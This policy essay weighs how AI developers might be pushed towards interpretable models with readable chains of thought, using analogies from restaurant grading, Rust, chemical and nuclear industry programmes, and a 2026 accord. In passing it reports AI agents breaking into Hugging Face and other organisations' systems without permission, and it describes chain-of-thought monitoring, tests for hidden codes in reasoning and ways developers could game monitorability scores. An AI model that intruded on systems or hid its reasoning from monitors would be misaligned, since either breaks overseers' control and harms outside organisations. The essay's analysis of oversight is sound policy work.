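Interpretable models also compare poorly with airbags in two other ways. An airbag protects its buyer, but many of the people an interpretable model would protect are not its customers. A driver who survives a crash can also tell her friends that an airbag saved her. If an engineer reads a chain of thought and stops an AI agent before it does any damage, there may be no accident to report, and the company has little reason to publicise the near miss.

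Even a popular safety feature may achieve less than expected. In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes, but that these devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers responded to the extra protection by driving faster. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, however, estimated that driver deaths in frontal crashes were about 24% lower in cars with airbags and belts than in cars with belts alone. Both findings could be right if airbags help in a given crash but also encourage riskier driving. Similarly, a company that can read its model's reasoning might trust the model with more dangerous work, and the most careful companies might be the first to buy such a model.

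### What crash tests changed

The American government publishes crash-test results so that buyers don't have to rely on carmakers' advertising. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly argued in a 1992 study that consumers paid little attention to the results and relied on other sources, such as trade publications (cited in *Government Failure*, a 2006 Brookings review of research on regulation). They also found that the tests predicted a car's real safety poorly, so consumers may have been right to look elsewhere. This evidence suggests that publishing the results changed little, but it is old, and later ratings may have worked better.

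Brookings adds that the test data did not cover rollovers or collisions between large sport utility vehicles and small cars. A heavy vehicle can protect its occupants while endangering the people it hits, so a rating based only on occupant safety can steer buyers towards cars that are more dangerous to others. A monitorability score could have a similar gap if it measured how easily customers could find errors in their own work but not how easily anyone could tell that an agent was about to attack an outside system.

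Buyers sometimes pay to prevent harm to others. In the late 1980s, American consumers learned that boats fishing for yellowfin tuna were killing dolphins, and campaigners called for boycotts. In April 1990 the three largest canners announced that they would label their tuna dolphin-safe, and other canners quickly followed. Congress required an observer on the boat to verify the claim that same year. Brookings cites research by Teisl, Roe and Hicks, who found that canned tuna gained market share after the labels appeared.

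The tuna case is probably the best precedent for a market that rewards AI developers for protecting outsiders. But the tuna campaign had a victim people could easily picture and a cheap product that almost anyone could refuse to buy. The break-in at Hugging Face attracted attention too, but a company that depends on a leading model for its daily work can't give it up as easily as shoppers can give up tuna. The harm from tuna fishing is also easier to measure, because an observer can count dead dolphins, whereas an auditor who reads a model's chain of thought may not know what it leaves out.

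### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades were a much clearer test of giving buyers information. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to turn its existing hygiene inspections into grades that customers could see. From 16 January 1998, a restaurant received an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79, on a card designed for its front window. Lower scores appeared on the card as numbers.

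Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores and quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They could separate the cards' effects from general trends in revenue because inspectors visited at random times, so some restaurants had cards when others did not yet. Cities within the county also made displaying the cards mandatory at different times. Before a city did so, its restaurants received cards but could choose whether to display them.

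Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, with sales of about $260,000 a year, an A was worth nearly $15,000 in annual revenue. Customers presumably cared about hygiene before the cards but had no way to act on it.

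Jin and Leslie found that compulsory grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Scores rose by 3.25 points where display was voluntary, but owners there may have been preparing because they expected it to become compulsory. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003.

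Good restaurants gained less when displaying grades was voluntary. Revenue at restaurants with an A rose by only 3.3%, and Jin and Leslie found no significant difference between them and restaurants with lower grades. They suggest that customers assumed a restaurant without a card had not yet been inspected, so one with a B could hide its grade without arousing suspicion. An AI developer that publishes no monitorability results may also avoid suspicion, since few customers know which tests it could have run.

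Some of the improvement in scores was not real. After the cards arrived, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were probably overlooking a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed an A. By their revenue estimates, an A was worth about $13,000 a year more than a B to an average restaurant, which might have made inspectors sympathetic.

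Jin and Leslie used hospital records to test whether kitchens had become cleaner, and estimated that compulsory cards reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20%. This became the study's most famous result, but later research overturned it. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2018) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the cards were introduced. The main cause of the outbreak seems to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch.

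Illness was falling across southern California as the outbreak ended. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by 19.5% in Los Angeles County and by 40.8% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties as if those counties had also introduced grades in 1998, and they found much the same apparent effect. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected the model, the benefit in Los Angeles disappeared.

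Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. Customers rewarded good grades and restaurants improved theirs, but nobody has shown that this reduced serious illness. Developers might likewise learn to score well on an interpretability grade while the real reasons for their models' outputs remained hidden.

In other respects, restaurants had an easier task than AI developers would. Diners bear most of the harm from a dirty kitchen, and they can avoid it by eating elsewhere. An inspector can find a cockroach or measure the temperature of food without understanding how the chef thinks. A restaurant can also clean its kitchen without making the food taste worse, whereas a language model built to be interpretable may be less capable.

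### Memory-safe languages

Programmers have accepted a design constraint similar to the one interpretability imposes. In older languages such as C and C++, a program can write data outside the space reserved for it. If it reserves room for a name of 100 characters and an attacker sends 500, the rest may overwrite neighbouring data and let the attacker take control. Memory-safe languages prevent most such errors. Rust, for example, rejects much risky code before it runs and adds checks to catch other errors during use. But programmers have to learn stricter rules and rewrite any old code they want to protect, and the checks sometimes slow a program down.

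Google has reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and below 20% in 2025. It did this without rewriting most of the old code. Serious flaws are concentrated in new or recently changed code, so Google used safer languages mainly for new work and let the older code mature.

Phone buyers had almost nothing to do with Google's move to Rust. They can't see which language a phone's software is written in, and hardly any of them would know to ask. Google had its own reason to want safer code, since it has to find and repair the flaws. It also reported in 2025 that it withdrew changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and that the Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. Programmers may use the two languages for different kinds of work, which would affect that comparison, but the safer language seems to have saved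 Google labour as well as preventing attacks.

This supports the idea that a developer might adopt an interpretable design to find faults sooner, even if customers don't care. Memory safety also became easier to adopt as more programmers learned Rust and its tools improved. But Google could introduce Rust one component at a time, and the phone still did everything it had done before. A developer can't make an opaque language model readable by replacing a few layers at a time. It would have to train a new model, which for now would probably be less capable. Rust is also easier to check, because a compiler enforces most of its rules automatically, while Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to trace each simple circuit.

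### Encrypted web connections

Encryption prevents anyone between a visitor and a website from reading or altering what the two send each other. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, a digital document that lets the browser confirm which site it has reached. Most certificates once cost money, and installing and renewing them took some technical work, so many small sites went without encryption. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates that a program could install and renew automatically.

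Browser makers then pressed the remaining unencrypted sites to adopt encryption. In July 2018, Google's Chrome began labeling every unencrypted page "Not secure". According to Let's Encrypt, the share of page loads using encryption rose from 58% in mid-2017 to 81% in early 2020. Much of that growth came before Chrome's label, and browsers had introduced milder warnings earlier, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed.

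Few people chose websites for their encryption, even though they would suffer if someone stole their passwords. They didn't need to, because browsers checked every connection for them and site owners wanted to avoid the warning shown on unencrypted sites. The marketplaces and cloud services that sell access to AI models could similarly label opaque models or list them below interpretable ones. That would put pressure on developers without requiring each customer to understand the difference.

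Such a label would need a quick, reliable test, and none exists for language models. It could also suggest more than it verifies. A certificate shows that a connection is private, but the site may still belong to a fraudster, since anyone can get a certificate for free. A label for readable reasoning could likewise confirm that a model writes out its steps in plain language without showing that those steps determined the answer.

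The biggest difference is that website owners accepted encryption once it cost them almost nothing, while an AI developer that gives up capability may lose customers every day. Developers also gave up little by keeping reasoning readable for as long as writing out the steps made models more capable, so a warning label for models without readable reasoning would have met the least resistance then.

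## When have voluntary industry safety programmes worked?

A company that would lose sales by adopting a safety practice alone can try to persuade its rivals to adopt it too. Such voluntary programmes have a mixed record. American nuclear operators and carmakers largely kept their promises, and factories that adopted an international environmental standard probably broke clean-air rules less often. But chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme reduced their pollution no faster than companies outside it. In the programmes that worked, someone could check what members did, and a regulator was usually ready to intervene.

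### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people. The disaster hurt the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Its ten principles and six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Nash, who studied such codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that citizens and governments distrust.

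Share prices give some idea of how much an accident at one company hurt the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, and tracked the share prices of other companies in the same line of business for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an accident lowered these prices by about 0.3% on average. The average drop was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and almost zero afterwards.

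The programme therefore seems to have protected companies from the effects of one another's accidents, but it could have done so by reassuring people without making the plants cleaner. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, to test whether members polluted less. It weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then compared each plant's emissions with the amount predicted from its number of employees and line of business.

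From 1990 to 1996, members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The second analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among companies outside the programme, perhaps because the programme drew critics' attention to them.

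A company could belong to Responsible Care without changing much. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but did not say how large they should be, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

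### Why poor performers join

King and Lenox also found that companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members. This is adverse selection, in which the least desirable members are the most likely to join because they have the most to gain. Suppose membership costs a company $1 million a year and halves its expected losses from protests, lawsuits and inspections. A clean company that expects to lose $1 million would save only $500,000, so it would stay out, while a dirty company that expects to lose $4 million would save $2 million, so it would join. A programme for readable AI could have the same problem if developers only had to publish a policy on monitorability, because the developer with the least readable model would benefit most from the protection of membership.

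Adverse selection can get worse over time if clean companies leave to avoid being associated with dirty ones. King and Lenox looked for this and found no sign of it. Large companies and well-known ones were also more likely to join, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members may have looked dirtier than they were if they reported their emissions more fully than non-members did.

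Members differed from non-members before they joined, so simply comparing the two groups can misstate the effect of membership. A company that finds pollution hard to reduce may join to get help, and its slow progress would then make the programme look less effective than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership costs the whole company less, and when Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too. Any change in Louisiana is then more likely to be an effect of membership. The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread from one plant to the other.

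Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of reductions. One possible reason is moral hazard, where a company already protected by membership makes less effort to cut pollution.

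The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Both estimates suggest that membership prevented accidents, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents than routine pollution because an explosion makes the news and lowers other companies' share prices. AI developers in a joint programme might likewise work hard to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face while neglecting less visible faults, such as a model's undisclosed use of religion in loan decisions.

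Adding an outside auditor may not be enough to fix a programme that lacks checks. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. An audit may achieve little if it confirms that a company has the right procedures without requiring better results.

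Barnett and King's study helps explain why the industry could be satisfied with the programme anyway. After 1989, an accident at a member's plant did less harm to other companies' share prices, and non-members benefited as much as members. Barnett and King attribute this mainly to openness, since members gave thousands of plant tours and supplied information quickly after an accident. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who agree to limit their catch need the fish to recover, whereas chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which they could improve by changing what people thought of them.

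### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators also shared a reputation, but their safety programme had inspectors and real penalties. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* reports that before the accident, many executives had treated a nuclear plant much like a coal-fired one and concentrated on its output. A panel set up by President Carter recommended a new industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

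The main study of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes the operators' position after Three Mile Island, when they realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO's founding chairman told industry colleagues that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". A company could no longer protect itself just by running its own plants well, so it had a reason to care about the worst operator's performance.

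The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. A team usually has about 20 members, according to the same journal's *The spill report*. INPO reports its findings to the company and then grades every plant at a conference of chief executives. The executives see the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plant comes last has to face other executives whose companies would suffer from an accident there, and who know enough about reactors to dismiss a poor excuse.

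A bad grade can also cost a plant money, because the industry's collective insurance company considers INPO's numerical rating of each plant when setting premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or to delay opening them, until they had fixed particular safety problems. If persuasion fails, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

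Rees considers INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but his evidence is a detailed history without a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join a programme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. Nuclear plants might have become safer after 1979 anyway because of stricter federal rules and greater experience. The shutdowns are better evidence that INPO changed what operators did, because a company gives up a lot of revenue when it shuts down a reactor.

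Nuclear operators could also cooperate more easily than AI developers would. There were only a few dozen operators, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs had little reason to fear losing customers to another. An AI developer that withdrew a model until its reasoning was readable could lose many customers within weeks. INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run plant looked like, while auditors of AI models still lack a test for faithful reasoning.

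### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, in 1996. To get a certificate, a factory reviews its environmental practices, makes a plan to correct problems and assigns responsibility for carrying it out. The standard strongly encourages an audit by an outside firm and requires a new audit each year to keep the certificate. It sets no limit on pollution, and a factory with a poor record can join. Setting up the system and paying for the first audit costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory.

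Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, asked whether certified factories obeyed American clean-air rules more often. They studied 3,709 factories, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001, and measured how many months each spent out of compliance in 2000 and 2001. Certified factories were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the rest 12.5%, a small raw difference.

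But factories choose whether to seek a certificate, and the choice may be related to how well they are run. For example, a manager who keeps missing legal deadlines may seek certification to get the factory organised. In a simple comparison, the certificate would then appear to cause the missed deadlines. To account for this, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each factory was to join, using facts such as its size, its emissions, how often inspectors visited and its record in 1995 and 1996, before most factories could have had a certificate. They then estimated the effect of joining on compliance, correcting for unmeasured traits that might influence both.

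After the correction, certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash round to 7%, or about 25 days a year. Most of this effect comes from the correction, which implies that the 151 factories would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certificates. Nobody observed that figure. The method works if a factory's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash argue that this assumption holds because clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping and seldom limit how much a factory emits. Their result held without the assumption, but they then had to rely on another one about how the unmeasured traits were distributed. The finding is plausible, but less certain than the figure of 25 days suggests.

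Factories with middling records were the most likely to join ISO 14001, which may have been an advantage. When Potoski and Prakash looked only at factories that had always complied before, the effect fell to 6.5 points, probably because those factories had less to improve. Adverse selection does little harm if a programme improves its poor performers. A programme that admits only developers whose models are already interpretable would have a good average score but might not change anyone's behaviour.

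Potoski and Prakash suggest that the outside audit explains why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, but they have no direct evidence for this, and the failure of Responsible Care's later audits counts against it. The programmes' results may also differ because the studies measured different things. A good management system can more easily help a factory file reports on time than reduce its emissions. But Prakash and Potoski later found, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, that certified factories also polluted less on average. Lim and Prakash cite that work and a study of American electronics factories with a similar result, but still describe the research on voluntary programmes as "not conclusive".

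ISO 14001 also shows that one large customer can spread a practice the public hardly notices. Ford required its suppliers to get certified. Only one of the three factory managers whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought the certificate meant anything to consumers. A bank or a government department could similarly require interpretable models from its suppliers, even if the public never asked for them.

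### The automatic braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In March 2016, 20 carmakers, which together sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States, promised to make it standard on nearly all their lighter vehicles by September 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) negotiated the pledge with them alongside the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. NHTSA expected the pledge to spread the technology three years sooner than a regulation could.

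The pledge was easy to track. Each year the carmakers reported how many of their new vehicles had the system, and NHTSA and IIHS published each company's figures. Only four of the 20 had fitted it to more than half of their 2017 models. By the end of 2020, ten had reached the target of 95%, and in December 2023 IIHS announced that all 20 had done so.

No carmaker faced a fine for missing the target, but none had much to gain by holding out. Automatic braking systems were becoming cheaper, cars that had them did better in crash-safety ratings, and adding them doesn't make a car worse at anything else. European law also began to require the technology on new models in 2022, so companies that sold cars on both continents needed it anyway. Since nearly every carmaker signed, we can't estimate how many cars would have had the system without the pledge by comparing signatories with others. The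 pledge probably sped up a change that most of the industry was already going to make, which is still useful if it prevents crashes in the meantime.

The carmakers had also agreed to a modest standard. In tests at 12 and 25 miles an hour, a system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 miles an hour in one test or 5 in both. In April 2024, NHTSA issued a much stricter rule that required cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. Carmakers were given until September 2029 to comply. Their main trade association, which had supported the pledge, challenged the rule in court in January 2025. AI developers could similarly agree to give every model a chain of thought and then resist a requirement that the chain of thought contain the model's real reasons.

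### Were the successes regulation in disguise?

| | Responsible Care | INPO | ISO 14001 | Braking pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | None at first; compulsory from 2005 | Inspections by INPO about every two years, and separately by the NRC | Yearly for certified factories | None; yearly figures from carmakers |
| Penalty for failure | Expulsion, in theory | Low ranking, dearer insurance, referral to the NRC | Possible loss of the certificate | Bad publicity |
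| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Limited to the certificate's good name | Weak, since buyers compare brands |
| Threat of regulation | Aimed at the industry as a whole | The NRC could close a single plant | Clean-air law already applied | A rule was likely, and followed in 2024 |
| Cost to members | Low for those that changed little | High for those that had to shut a plant | $25,000 to over $100,000 per factory to start | Equipment for every car, but rivals paid too |
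| Result | Pollution fell no faster; accidents may have fallen | Some operators accepted costly shutdowns; the effect on accidents is hard to isolate | Probably better compliance | All 20 met a modest standard |

A sceptic could make a good case that the successful programmes were really a form of government regulation. INPO could threaten to involve an agency with the power to close a reactor. Factories that inspectors visited more often were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, and Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would work if the law were weaker. The benefit they measured, better compliance with the law, depends on having a law. The carmakers made their pledge to the agency that would otherwise have written a rule.

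But chemical companies feared regulation too, and Responsible Care still failed to reduce their pollution. A threat to regulate a whole industry gives each company only a weak incentive to behave. Suppose strict new rules would cost each of 20 companies $10 million, and one company's carelessness raises the chance of those rules by 5 percentage points. The careless company can expect to lose $500,000, so it will still be careless if that saves it $1 million. Its 19 rivals can together expect to lose $9.5 million. The NRC's threat worked differently because the NRC could close the offending plant and leave the others open.

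The threat of regulation can even make a weak programme more attractive. If a programme persuades politicians that an industry has reformed, its members may avoid new rules without changing what they do. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft cites a study that examined the chemical association's confidential documents and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. The braking pledge succeeded, but it may also have delayed a rule. In 2017, NHTSA rejected a petition to make automatic braking compulsory, partly because it considered the steps already under way sufficient. It issued the 2024 rule only after Congress had ordered one.

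INPO added something that the NRC could not easily provide. The NRC was already licensing reactors before Three Mile Island, but its oversight did not prevent the accident. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for the oil industry. It reasoned that a government agency could never match private companies' expertise and knowledge of their own operations, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The *Safety is not proprietary* chapter of the commission's report called for more effective government oversight but considered the industry's commitment to changing its own safety culture most crucial. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, insisted that any new body should add to strong federal regulation, not replace it.

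Companies also need a regulator's backing because antitrust rules in the United States often restrict how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. King and Lenox cite this as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. INPO could avoid the problem by passing its findings to the NRC, which had the legal power to act on them.

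## What would lead AI developers to adopt interpretable designs?

A developer is likely to adopt an interpretable design if it gives up little, or if customers, courts, rivals or regulators make opaque models expensive to sell. Governments and companies could encourage adoption through research funding, public disclosure, legal liability, shared standards or requirements. Most of these measures work only if someone can tell whether a model is interpretable. Anyone can check this for a model simple enough to write as a points sheet, but nobody can yet check it for a leading language model, which weakens almost every proposal for making language models interpretable.

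### Five conditions

Costly safety practices have spread in other industries under some combination of five conditions:

1. The practice costs little, or its cost is falling.
2. Outsiders can check who has adopted it.
3. Failures hurt the firm that causes them, or its whole industry.
4. Large buyers or gatekeepers insist on it.
5. Firms that hold out pay a penalty.

Points sheets for assessing loan applicants and hospital patients lose little accuracy and are easy to check, so lenders and hospitals have used them without much outside pressure. Developers have weaker incentives to adopt interpretable language models. The weight-sparse transformer is far too expensive for a frontier model. Recurrent depth and better pretraining both move reasoning out of the written text. A rich company could afford to avoid recurrent depth, but few developers would give up better pretraining.

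Outsiders with access to a model's design can work out how many steps it can compute without writing anything, but they can't certify that the text it does write gives the model's real reasons. Developers are also wary of sharing the design. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic would "generally seek" to share architectural information with outside evaluators if it was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but considers the risk of leaks high.

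Failures have begun to hurt the companies that cause them. Besides OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, Anthropic has reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The heads of several leading companies said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down. Their position is a little like that of nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, except that AI companies compete much harder for customers. Less visible faults, such as a model marking down loan applicants for their religion, have no such effect because they don't make the news.

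Large buyers such as banks could insist on interpretable models, but banks can usually satisfy their regulators with post-hoc explanations. Marketplaces could put warning labels on models that are hard to interpret, but they have no reliable test to base the labels on. Developers that don't adopt interpretable designs therefore face almost no penalty. For example, OpenAI drew criticism for Astra's lower monitorability but still sold the model.

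Research on cooperation between rivals points to similar obstacles. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's 2019 description of a race to the bottom on safety, in which all developers would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by defecting. In their paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that cooperation is more likely when developers:

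- trust one another to cooperate;
- gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- lose little if they cooperate and a rival doesn't;
- gain little by exploiting a rival's cooperation;
- lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Developers' public warnings suggest that many already expect to lose a lot if nobody cooperates. They have less reason to trust one another, because they can't see inside each other's models, and a developer that gives up capability on its own may lose many customers.

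### What companies have promised so far

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement.

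None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires an interpretable model or a readable chain of thought. The duty to monitor alignment comes closest because developers can fulfill it by reading the chain of thought, but they could also comply by monitoring only what their models do. The accord also has no penalties, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it and that Trump praised developers for "tremendous self-policing".

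The government has since added some pressure. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a White House task force began work in October and told developers to report incidents. In December, the six companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. According to Stan, each will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. These promises are still voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A developer could naturally use its timetable to make a commitment on readable reasoning. OpenAI, for example, could specify the limit on lost monitorability that it has said it will not cross.

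Another promise, to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, may do more for interpretability. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that leading developers offer this access, including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Unlike the public, these evaluators could read raw chains of thought and might be able to confirm how a model is built.

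Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed creating an industry standards body. The talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. It is not yet clear whether such a body would cover interpretability.

Developers' record on earlier promises gives only limited guidance. In 2023, OpenAI and other leading companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, including in cybersecurity. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that executives called for faster testing, which did not include adequate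 security checks. That doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise, because it had promised to test its models and did so. But a promise to test is weak evidence of how carefully a company will test when it is in a hurry.

Companies have a better record on monitorability. OpenAI largely followed the 2025 appeal to test chains of thought and publish the results. Davies and Bearman also note that developers in a pilot study gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to internal models and their raw chains of thought. Neither step required developers to give up capability, so both are weak evidence about whether a developer would keep a promise to sell a less capable model.

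### Publishing how readable a model is

A developer that has to publish a measure of monitorability may lose reputation if the figure falls, and its rivals can see whether it is holding back too. Davies and Bearman want frontier developers to report five indicators:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the model's raw chains of thought and check relevant details of its architecture;
- how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4;
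- how the model scores on several tests of faithfulness;
- what proportion of harmful behaviour escapes the monitoring system;
- how much better a monitor performs with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

They chose these from 21 candidates, which they scored partly on whether outsiders could verify the result and whether developers were likely to agree. The requirement to reveal architecture is new. The first version of the study, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, asked only for outside access to chains of thought and the other four indicators. After the reports about Astra, access to a model's chain of thought no longer seemed enough to show that the model needed it.

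One of the faithfulness tests checks for hidden codes by rewording a chain of thought without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse at the task, the exact wording was carrying information that an ordinary reader would miss. Other tests use hints, as Anthropic's did, or check whether removing part of the text harms performance. Each test can expose one kind of unfaithful reasoning, but a model that passes them all could still be unfaithful in another way.

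The audit checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published on these five indicators by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported how much the chain of thought helps a monitor, and partly reported the other four. Complete reporting therefore looks feasible. But each company uses its own tests and definitions, so a customer can't use the results to decide which model is easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators with deeper access repeat the audit, since the published figures come mostly from developers' own evaluations.

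At its best, disclosure could do for AI what grade cards did for restaurants in Los Angeles. The main objection is that a developer can publish a bad result and continue as before, as OpenAI did with Astra. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputation alone may not be enough. Disclosure may even make a decline in how easily models can be monitored seem normal, because no developer stands out when all three leading ones report the same problem. Google DeepMind has called its Gemini 4 Argon model "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models.

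Developers might also train their models to score well on a test without becoming easier to monitor. Davies and Bearman try to prevent this by specifying what developers should report and letting them choose the test. A test that isn't fixed in advance is harder to train for, but a developer can choose one on which its own model does well. Outside auditors could solve both problems by giving every developer's model the same test and changing it regularly.

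### Research money and government purchasing

Public research funding could reduce the interpretability tax. A company that discovers how to make models interpretable with less loss of capability may not profit much from it, because rivals can copy the idea, so companies probably do less of this research than would be best for the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes grants, prizes and tax credits, including credits for companies that adopt interpretable AI. It also suggests advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

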